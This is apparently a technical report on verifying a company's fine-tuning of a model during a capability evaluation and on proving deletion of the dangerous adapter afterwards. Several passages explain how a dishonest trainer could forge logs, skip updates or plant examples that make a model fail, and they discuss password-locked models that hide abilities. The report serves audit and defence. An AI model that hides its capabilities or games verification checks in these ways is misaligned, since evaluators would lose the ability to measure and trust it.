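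The attacks exploit the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the training examples. A dishonest trainer can start from "random" weights that are already close to the final ones. It can also add slight noise to the examples, or reorder them, so that each gradient points in the direction the trainer wants. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes a related problem called forgeability, in which a trainer replaces some examples in the log with others that would have produced almost the same updates. The log then passes the check but doesn't prove which data the trainer used.

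A company that trains on the institute's data would have much less freedom, because the institute chooses the examples, the joint seed fixes their order, and the company has already committed to the starting weights. The tolerance, δ, is a more serious weakness. Jia and colleagues suggest setting it to the average size of a few updates. If the company saves its weights after every step, it could skip a step of average size and still pass. That hardly matters in a run of 100,000 steps, but it matters more in the institute's run, which has only 30 steps over three passes.

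Saving a copy of an adapter at every training step takes little storage. For the rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.3-70B, each copy with its optimizer state takes about 330 MB, so all 30 steps take about 10 GB.

### Testing for memorised data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a test that takes less compute. It relies on a model temporarily overfitting to the data it has just seen. The test measures how well a model has memorised an example by subtracting the loss on that example from the average loss on unseen examples. If the owner trained as reported, this difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example.

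The size of the jump can also help estimate how much data the company skipped. The reference is the range containing the smallest 10% of jumps among unseen examples. Suppose only 1% of trained examples fall in that range. If the company secretly skipped half the solutions, about 5.5% of all solutions would fall in it (half of 1% plus half of 10%). Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 0.55, so the institute could conclude that the company skipped at most 55%. The institute would need some unseen solutions for comparison, which could come from its development set.

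Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters and also examined public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to one billion. Checking 1% of the data added about 1.3% to the compute used for the original training. The tests detected invented checkpoints and spliced training runs.

The method has three important limits for elicitation:

- It can't reveal extra data, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Retraining a suspicious stretch can reveal it, but a modest addition in a few places may slip through. A company could add a handful of examples that teach the model to fail.
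- It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the training data in advance.
- The verifier has to see the weights, the code and the data.

Their main GPT-2 runs made just under one pass over a very large dataset. The memorisation effect also appeared in a run with two passes, but they say the tests may need changes for models trained on less data over many passes, which is how elicitation is usually done.

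### Recomputing the steps

Repeating the training would be the most direct check, but computers often give different answers to the same calculation because rounding makes the order of addition matter. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds back to 100 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives a calculation that comes to 0 on NVIDIA's L40S GPU and 0.0020 on its A100.

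Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed these differences by computing at higher precision, rounding the intermediate results, and recording which way they rounded close cases. They reproduced training and fine-tuning exactly on three types of GPU, but their largest model was a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters.

*Verde* (2025) has at least two servers do the same training. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they differ, then the single operation responsible within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The training has to be run at least twice, and Verde's reproducible operations also slowed a one-billion-parameter Llama model by about 60%. The method works only if at least one server does the training as agreed. An owner with secret weights would probably accept a second server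 only if it was another enclave.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the newest system. The provider saves its complete training state at regular intervals, including the adapter, the optimizer's averages, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. It also commits to a record of every step. After the provider has sealed these records, the auditor chooses at random which steps to repeat. The repeated numbers must match exactly, which removes the tolerance that weakened proof-of-learning.

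If *k* of *N* steps are bad and the auditor checks *s* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) / C(*N*, *s*),

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* items from *n*. In a run of 200 steps, checking ten would catch a single bad step 5% of the time, five bad steps 23% of the time, and ten bad steps 41% of the time. (The odds improve if the auditor also repeats the steps leading up to each one it picked.) A single bad step can be enough to spoil a run, since every later step can be a correct calculation from damaged weights.

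Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by first checking steps with unusual losses or update sizes. This suspicious group included 9 of the 15 steps with altered step sizes, but only 1 of the 15 with skipped updates. For the same chance of picking a bad step, the targeted audit took 49% and 67% less time than a purely random one in two tests with altered step sizes, but 38% more with skipped updates. Setting the budgets required knowing where the bad steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

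The researchers ran the whole system on a model with 7 billion parameters, and in separate tests they exactly reproduced 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion. A larger model spread over several GPUs may be harder to reproduce because the GPUs have to add their results together.

For supervised elicitation, the institute can repeat every step of all thirty runs instead of sampling, since this would take only about two more hours in confidential mode. Sampling is useful for reinforcement learning, which takes thousands of steps. If the company tampers with a tenth of them and the auditor repeats 30 at random, the chance of missing every altered step is about 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or 4%.

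The auditor in this system has to see the weights and the data. An older proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), gives the verifier only hashes and repeats the steps on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection or permanent storage. Jin and colleagues' system, AFTUNE, similarly repeats parts of the run in enclaves on the provider's premises. It divides a run into blocks of a few layers and a few steps. With blocks of four layers by three steps, the institute's 30-step run on an 80-layer model would have 200 blocks. The client picks some blocks, an enclave recomputes them, and the client receives only the verdict.

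AFTUNE needs only processor enclaves, which are widely available. Jin and colleagues tested it on several open-weight models and report modest overhead. Their comparison allows for floating-point differences, however, which again leaves a little room to cheat. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) also uses a processor enclave, but keeps the optimizer and the model's state inside it during training. An ordinary GPU computes the gradients, and the enclave recomputes a random sample of them. In both systems the provider can read the training data, so they suit open owner-run training.

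Repeating a run with the company's own secret trainer would also repeat any faults in that trainer. If the trainer zeroes its gradients, it will zero them again, and every number will match the first run. The institute therefore still needs either the gradient check or a trainer whose code it can read.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The prover first commits to the weights and the data, then writes the whole training step as equations between whole numbers, with arithmetic that wraps around at a very large prime. The verifier asks the prover to combine these equations into a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point, rather than checking each equation. A false polynomial of degree *d* can agree with the true one at no more than *d* points, so with about 2<sup>254</sup>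 points to choose from, the verifier will almost certainly detect a false claim. For functions that don't reduce to simple arithmetic, such as exponentials, the proof uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, proved single steps of LoRA training, each using one example, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a step took 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 GPU, and making the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than four seconds.

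Three passes over 300 solutions would require 900 such proofs. For the slowest 13-billion-parameter model, these would take 2.6 days, or 8.4 days if the prover has to make new commitments every time. Thirty runs would take between 78 and 251 days on one GPU, and a 70-billion-parameter model would take longer. More GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that takes 31 seconds per step for a rank-16 adapter and 2,048 tokens. At that speed, one run would take about eight hours. But according to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the paper doesn't give the size of the model. They estimate that proving a LoRA step takes about a thousand times as much work as the step itself.

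Proving full training is harder still because training is long, involves randomness, and carries information from each step to the next (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for a small image classifier.

Liang and colleagues prove the finished model's score but not how the model was trained. The owner commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the owner proves what loss the model reaches on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The owner must disclose the architecture and the auditor must disclose the test texts, so the method doesn't suit an evaluation in which both sides need to keep these secret.

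Proofs of training have a similar problem, because the prover needs both the weights and the data in readable form. If the owner is the prover, it can read the evaluator's example solutions. If an enclave is the prover, its signed record is already evidence of the run and takes far less computation to produce. Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore mainly useful when the evaluator is willing to disclose its examples but trusts neither the owner nor the chip's manufacturer.

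The provers also convert the model to whole or fixed-point numbers first, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from ordinary training. Someone would have to check whether this modified training can still reveal hidden capabilities.

| Method | Largest language model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the original training, without repeating any steps |
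| Exact replay on different GPUs (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | A second training run |
| Reproducible operations (*Verde*) | 1 billion | About 60% slower, on at least two servers |
| Sampled replay (*ReplayAudit*) | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for exact replay | Grows with the number of steps repeated |
| Proof of LoRA steps (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion | 5 to 13 minutes per example, with commitments |
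| Proof of the final score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | About 2 minutes per 512 tokens, for the main operations |

### A minimum set of checks

No evaluator has published or tested a complete set of checks for this situation. The sets below are this report's own combinations, based on the methods' known strengths and gaps.

All three arrangements need the same four steps. The owner commits to the base weights before it receives any data. The evaluator asks about its planted facts before and after training, because if the model already knew them, correct answers afterward wouldn't show that it was trained on the data. A locked model goes through the same software with the same settings. The owner or the enclave numbers every run and reports every score.

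Open owner-run training needs the most work afterwards. The company should:

- use a seed that both sides helped to choose;
- save its complete state after every step, and seal the records before the institute chooses what to check;
- load the saved states into an enclave, where a trainer that the institute trusts repeats every step of a short run or a random sample of a long one.

If the company trains the model inside an enclave, the institute can rely on the enclave's signed record instead of replaying the run, provided that the enclave won't start when a hash is wrong. If the institute can't read the training code, it also needs the gradient check. The parties should settle the training settings before the run, or agree on several and try them all, because neither a signed record nor an exact replay can show that the company chose good ones.

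In evaluator-directed training, the institute chooses the data, the loss and the settings, so it mainly has to check that the owner carried out each operation as requested. It can check whether the loss on a batch falls after an update, as it usually should with a suitable step size. The institute should also hash the base weights at the start of each run, apply the gradient check at a few random steps, and occasionally send the same sequence of calls to a clean copy of the model to see whether the losses match.

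If the pipeline recovers only part of the locked model's hidden ability, the institute should improve the training and try again. If there isn't time, it should report the real model's score as a lower bound, along with the share of the locked ability that the pipeline recovered.

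## How are the fine-tuned weights destroyed, and what would prove it?

After the institute has its score and has checked the training, the enclave still holds a model that may be much better at attacking water plants than the one the company brought in. The company doesn't want this version to leak, because it would be blamed for the damage. The public would suffer that damage, so it has even more reason to want the model destroyed. The institute also worries that its examples could leak, since an adapter can preserve parts of the solutions it was trained on.

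Someone who stole only the adapter could not run the dangerous model, because that also requires the base weights. The company has those, as would a thief who had already stolen them. For the institute, destroying the adapter therefore mostly means making sure the company never gets it. The company might have a legitimate reason to want it, such as testing its safeguards against the strongest attacker it can build. Before training starts, when neither party knows how capable the variant will be, they should agree on whether the company can have the adapter.

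### Every copy that has to go

A training run leaves many copies behind. The sizes below are for the rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Copy | Where it may be | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | GPU memory, disk | 66 MB |
| Optimizer state | GPU memory, checkpoints | 262 MB |
| Checkpoints, with optimizer state | Host memory, disk | 330 MB each, or about 300 GB for thirty runs of 30 steps |
| Merged weights | GPU memory, disk | 141 GB each |
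| Leftover data in memory | GPU and host memory | Up to the whole memory |
| Caches and swap files | Disk | Varies |
| Logs and crash files | Disk, monitoring systems | From a few kilobytes to the whole memory |
| Sampled answers | Evaluator's compartment | A few megabytes |
| Backups and snapshots | The cloud provider's storage | Up to the whole disk |

Swap files are easy to forget because the operating system creates them automatically. When memory runs short, it moves some of the data in memory to these files on disk, and that data can include part of an adapter. If the institute made a locked copy of the company's model to test the training software, that copy must be destroyed too.

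The fine-tuned model's transcripts need as much care as its weights. If the model solves 70 tasks, its transcripts contain 70 working attacks, and someone could train another model on them. The institute may want to keep a few transcripts to support its findings, but it should guard them as closely as its own solutions to the tasks.

Leftover weights in GPU memory would be fairly easy to use. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that common software such as PyTorch and vLLM keeps a model's weights in large unbroken blocks that stay in place while the model is loaded. Someone who could read the raw memory would not have to assemble the weights from scattered pieces.

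### Erasure by destroying a key

Finding and overwriting every file is slow and unreliable, especially on solid-state drives, which often write new data to a fresh location and leave the old data in place. It is simpler to encrypt everything from the start and then destroy the key, a method called cryptographic erase. An enclave already encrypts its memory this way. In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, software inside the enclave also uses keys that exist only in that memory to encrypt anything written to disk.

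For a training run, the process could go like this:

1. The enclave starts, and the chip makes the memory key.
2. Software inside the enclave picks a random 256-bit disk key and keeps it in the protected memory.
3. The company's weights and the institute's solutions arrive encrypted, and the enclave decrypts them only in memory.
4. The trainer encrypts every checkpoint and temporary file with the disk key before writing it.
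5. After the test, the enclave releases the approved scores.
6. The software overwrites the adapter and the disk key, clears the GPU's memory and signs a record that it has done so.
7. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

Overwriting the 32-byte encryption key has the same practical effect as wiping the whole disk. The disk may still hold 300 GB of encrypted checkpoints, but nobody can read them without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, and a computer trying 10<sup>18</sup> keys a second would need around 10<sup>51</sup> years to go through them.

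The current US guidance on this is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published by the standards agency NIST as SP 800-88 Revision 2, which replaced a 2014 edition. According to NIST's (2025) summary of the changes, the new edition gathers its advice on cryptographic erase into one section and covers more types of key. It points to ISO/IEC 19790 for destroying the keys, and for most other methods it now refers readers to outside specifications such as IEEE 2883.

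The guidance covers storage equipment that an organisation is about to reuse or throw away. The parties can use it to check whether they have properly erased a disk, but not whether somebody copied the adapter to another disk earlier.

### How key destruction can fail

Each of these problems would leave a readable copy behind:

- Somebody exported the adapter earlier. Destroying the enclave's key has no effect on a file that left in readable form or under a different key.
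- Another system has the key. The cloud provider's key service might store it, or an administrator might have backed it up.
- The enclave can recreate the key. Some enclaves derive a disk key from the chip's secret and the software's fingerprint, so that they can read their old files after a restart. Anyone who restored a snapshot of the disk and started the same software could then recover the adapter.
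- Some data reached the disk unencrypted, perhaps in a swap file or a crash file.
- The enclave never shut down, perhaps because the party that launched it, the only one able to switch it off, left it running.

BitRaser, which sells data-wiping software, similarly warns in its summary of the NIST guidance that cryptographic erase may be unsuitable if someone has backed up the keys, placed them with a third party or stored them externally, or if the data was ever stored unencrypted. NIST says that externally managed keys are "potentially acceptable" in certain cases, but the parties would do better to avoid them for a dangerous adapter.

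A new random key for each run prevents the snapshot problem, but a crash then makes everything saved during the run unreadable. If the enclave fails at step 900, it can't resume from the checkpoint at step 800. This hardly matters for supervised fine-tuning, where a run takes minutes. A reinforcement-learning run of several thousand steps might have to start again, so the parties may prefer to let a second attested enclave also hold the key until the run ends, though they would then have to shut down both enclaves.

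The parties can write a deadline into the approved software in case the enclave never shuts down. At the deadline, the software destroys its keys whether or not anyone has sent a command.

Destroying the key that encrypts the main processor's memory does nothing to weights on the GPU. An H100 keeps data in its own memory unencrypted, and relies on access controls and on the memory being inside the same package as the GPU chip to protect it. According to NVIDIA's 2023 account of confidential computing on the H100, the firmware scrubs the GPU's memory when the GPU resets after a customer has finished. Cutting the power also erases this kind of memory, usually within seconds.

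The institute can't inspect the firmware, so it has to rely on NVIDIA's claims about the scrubbing. It could add some protection by having its own software overwrite the GPU's memory before the reset.

### Proof that the code ran and proof that no copy survives

Proving that the erasing code ran is fairly easy in an enclave. Attestation identifies the software, which signs a statement after overwriting the adapter. *PURE* (2019), by De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, applies the same idea to small embedded devices, using remote attestation to prove that a device has erased or reset its memory.

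In *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, written for the data-erasure company Blancco, Connolly explains a related distinction in the new NIST guidance. "Verification" checks that the erasing operation finished, while "validation" checks that it worked on the data. If a program reports that it has overwritten a disk, but the drive silently skipped a damaged area, the operation passes verification and should fail validation. Neither check covers copies on other machines.

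No test of a disk or a chip can prove that no copy of the weights exists anywhere. The parties can get stronger evidence by showing that no copy left the enclave. If the enclave had only one output channel, and only 27 bytes of scores went through it in thirty runs, nobody took a 66 MB adapter out through that channel. Egress records are therefore better evidence about surviving copies than a deletion certificate, and the parties have to start keeping them before training begins.

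*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes collecting such records outside the enclave as well, by placing taps on every wire that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash everything that passes, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. For one machine, even a record of how much data left would help, because an outgoing transfer of 66 MB after training would look suspicious even if nobody could decrypt it.

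The Gemini pilots provide little evidence about how to destroy fine-tuned weights or prove that they are gone. The enclave was shut down afterwards, but no model had been trained in it, and Trask and colleagues do not report testing whether the data was gone.

### Proofs of secure erasure

If the institute trusts neither the company that hosts the machine nor the maker of the chips, it can still test whether the machine's memory is empty by filling it. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced this method, called proof of secure erasure, to remove malicious software from cheap devices such as wireless sensors.

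In the simplest version, the verifier sends exactly as much random data as the device can store, and the device sends it all back. A device that kept even 100 bits of old data would have no room for 100 of the random bits and would have to guess them, with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of being right.

The device can return a short checksum of the data instead of sending all of it back. An ordinary hash would not be safe, because the device could compute it as the data streamed in, without storing the data. Perito and Tsudik use a checksum that needs a secret key, and take the key from the last bits the verifier sends. The device can't start computing the checksum until it has received all the data, so it has to store the data.

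On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28 seconds. The proof depends on three assumptions: the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, nobody has modified the hardware, and the device gets no outside help during the test. A company could violate the first assumption by installing extra memory, or the third by having a second computer store the random data and answer for the device.

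Later methods use timing to rule out outside help. The verifier asks for small pieces of the stored data and sets a deadline too short for a distant helper to meet. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) presents such protocols.

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) compared seven erasure protocols on three small microcontrollers in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*. No protocol was best in every setting. On the fastest device, one protocol took 1.3 seconds to process 8 KB but guaranteed the erasure of only 1/32 of it. Another covered all 8 KB in 1.9 seconds but assumed the device had no outside help. The protocols that accounted for possible outside help guaranteed 90% after 71 timed exchanges and would have needed hundreds for 99%.

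These proofs show that the device no longer has the old data in its working memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues point out that the proofs are not meant to establish permanent destruction. A laboratory with physical access might still recover traces from the hardware.

### Trying it on AI hardware

The engineering company Amodo Design has begun to test the method on machines with H200 GPUs. Its *Memory Wipes* considers two ways to fill the memory. The verifier can send the random data over the network, which would take two to three hours for the 500 TB in a full rack of servers. Or the verifier can send a short seed, from which the machine calculates the data itself.

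Amodo Design chose the second way, which creates an opportunity to cheat. A machine that can calculate the data could throw some of it away and recalculate it when asked. To prevent this, each stored value, or label, depends on earlier ones:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*<sub>1</sub>), …, *L*(*p<sub>k</sub>*)),

where *H* is a hash function and *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>k</sub>* are the locations that feed into location *n*. Recalculating a missing label then takes a long chain of hashes. Let *q* be the number of hashes a cheat can do before the reply is due, and γ the smallest number needed to rebuild a label. The test is secure if *q* < γ. At 40.9 million hashes a second and a time limit of one millisecond, *q* is 40,900, so Amodo Design set γ to 65,536 for the main memory.

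The security takes time, because the machine has to calculate many labels that it doesn't store. Filling 130 GiB with a single structure would mean calculating about 9.1 trillion labels, over 2,000 times as many as fit in the memory, and would take 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller chunks makes this much faster. From their measurements, Amodo Design estimate 43 minutes for one GB200 compute tray, a newer type of server unit, if it has no disks. With 15 TB of disk, it could take more than 24 hours, since the test drive slowed to about 160 MiB per second once its fast cache was full.

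These times are acceptable for an evaluation that lasts weeks, particularly if the institute trains on a machine without disks. The checkpoints from one supervised run take only about 10 GB, so they fit in memory. With a single machine, the institute could also send the random data. Filling the 1,128 GB of GPU memory in a machine with eight H200s would take about 23 seconds at 400 gigabits per second, the network speed Amodo Design assume.

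Erasing an adapter is harder to prove than erasing a full model because an adapter is so small. Amodo Design expect to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, for the operating system and drivers that carry out the test. That is negligible compared with 141 GB of model weights, but 1 GiB could hold sixteen copies of the rank-16 adapter.

Spot checks can find an adapter elsewhere in memory. If a share *s* of the random data is missing, *t* random checks will hit a gap with probability

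1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

An adapter hidden in the H200 machine's GPU memory would displace about 0.006% of the data, so detecting it with 99% probability would take roughly 79,000 checks. At one millisecond each, the checks would take less than a minute and a half.

The test covers only the equipment included in it, so a copy in another building would survive any number of successful wipes. Amodo Design stress that the verifier has to wipe all the memory at the same time, because otherwise the operator can move data from a disk that has not yet been wiped to one that has already passed. Network switches also have memory, and nobody has yet worked out how to include them.

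In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) test whether timing can show where data is stored. They place a block of random data in a GPU's memory and later ask for a calculation that has to read it in an unpredictable order. If the operator has moved the block to the main processor's memory, the answer takes longer to arrive. This delay could reveal an operator who frees up space on the GPU during a wipe. They call their measurements heuristic indicators and do not claim that they prove anything, so a normal reply time should count as weak evidence.

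### Training the variant again

Even if deletion were perfect, the company would still have the base weights. If it also has the institute's 300 solutions, it can train the variant again, and three passes over the solutions take less than three minutes of computing on one machine with eight GPUs. So after open owner-run training, deleting the adapter does little to keep the company from having the dangerous model. Deletion mainly protects against someone stealing the trained adapter.

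The company may not need all the solutions to rebuild the variant. In the experiments with password-locked models, a single demonstration often restored most of a hidden ability on tasks with long answers. The sixteen solutions the institute was willing to disclose, or a few of the variant's successful transcripts, might be enough.

How much deletion achieves depends on where the ability came from. If the base model could already attack water plants and training only brought this out, the ability remains in the base weights after the adapter is deleted. The company could probably recover it with a few examples of its own, and would know from a high score that it was worth trying. If the 300 solutions taught the model something new, deletion removes more, because nobody can easily rebuild the variant without those solutions.

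If the model is fine-tuned inside an enclave, the company and the institute need each other to rebuild the exact variant, because the company keeps the base weights and the institute keeps the solutions. Rebuilding it is useful if they later disagree about the result.

The institute should therefore not report that deleting the adapter has removed the danger. If a few examples were enough to raise the score from nine to seventy, anyone who holds the base weights could recreate the fine-tuned model with equally few. In that case, protecting the base weights matters more than destroying any one adapter.

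### Keeping enough to settle a dispute

Suppose the score rises to seventy, and the company claims that the grader made mistakes or that the solutions gave away the test answers. Once the variant is destroyed, nobody can examine the model that earned the score. An institute that reports a low score has the same problem if someone later finds that the model is dangerous.

Evidence kept for a dispute can contain what the parties want to destroy. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check that a model has forgotten certain data, notes that proof-of-learning logs typically list the model's weights, the data points and the update rule for each step. Keeping such a log means keeping the adapter and the solutions. The institute should finish any audit that needs the saved states, then delete them.

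The parties have three main options:

| Option | What remains | Use in a dispute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate deletion | The scores and the signed record | The parties can repeat the training and compare scores | A new run may give a different model |
| Hashes only | The same, plus hashes of the inputs and the adapter | The parties can repeat the training and check that they get the same adapter | It works only if training is exactly repeatable and both sides keep their inputs |
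| Encrypted copy with a split key | The encrypted adapter and the shares of its key | The parties can test the original model again | The dangerous model still exists |

A hash takes up 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the adapter. It can't be used to recover the adapter, only to confirm that a file someone produces later is the right one. The proposal to fingerprint a data centre's traffic has the same limit, since an auditor who challenges a hash needs somebody to supply the original data. To recreate the adapter after an evaluation, the company would have to keep the exact base weights and the institute its exact solutions. They would also need the same software and type of GPU, because a single rounding difference changes the hash completely.

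To split a key *k*, the enclave picks a random number *a* of the same length and computes *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. If the key is 1011 and *a* is 0110, then *b* is 1101. The company gets *a*, the institute gets *b*, and the enclave destroys *k*. Neither share alone gives any information about the key. To open the copy, both parties send their shares to a new attested enclave, which combines them to recover *k* and runs the agreed test.

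Either party can make the copy permanently unreadable by destroying its own share, so the institute doesn't have to trust the company to delete anything. But a party that expects to lose a dispute could destroy its share on purpose. A trusted third party would solve this if the enclave made three shares, any two of which could recover the key. One way is to hide the key in a straight line:

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *rx* (mod *p*),

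where *r* is random and *p* is a prime number larger than the key. The three parties receive *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). Any two points fix the line and therefore *k*, while one point fits every possible key. With *k* = 7, *r* = 3 and *p* = 11, the shares are 10, 2 and 5. The drawback is that two parties now have to destroy their shares to delete the copy, and the company could recover the adapter if the third party helped it.

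Research on verifying how countries use AI chips similarly separates collecting evidence from examining it. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system in which the parties commit to records as they are made, and inspectors later examine random samples in a place with no network connection. An encrypted adapter could also be taken to such a place, which would lower the risk of keeping it.

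For the institute's supervised runs, keeping only hashes seems the best choice. The runs are short and take little compute to repeat, and researchers have reproduced adapter training exactly on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Before deleting anything, the institute should check that exact reproduction also works on the company's model by repeating one run and comparing the hashes. If the hashes differ, or if a long reinforcement-learning run would take too much compute to repeat, a split-key copy with a fixed expiry date is a reasonable fallback. If the variant turns out to be far more dangerous than expected, immediate deletion may be worth the loss of evidence.

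### Orders to delete models

Regulators have already made companies destroy models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The order required Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos, along with the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. A 2022 settlement imposed a similar requirement on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data its Kurbo app had collected from children.

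These cases are a useful precedent because they show that a company may have to give up a model along with the data it was derived from. They are much less helpful on how to prove the deletion. Everalbum had to confirm it in a written statement under penalty of perjury, but the order did not require a technical test of its computers. The threat of prosecution may deter a company from lying, but its sworn statement would still miss any backup it had forgotten.

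The institute could put similar terms in its contract with the company. The terms should name the adapter, merged weights, checkpoints and transcripts, set a date for destroying them, and require a sworn statement about any copies outside the enclave. The contract should also forbid the company from retraining the variant on the institute's examples, since it could otherwise comply with the deletion clause and recreate the same model within minutes.
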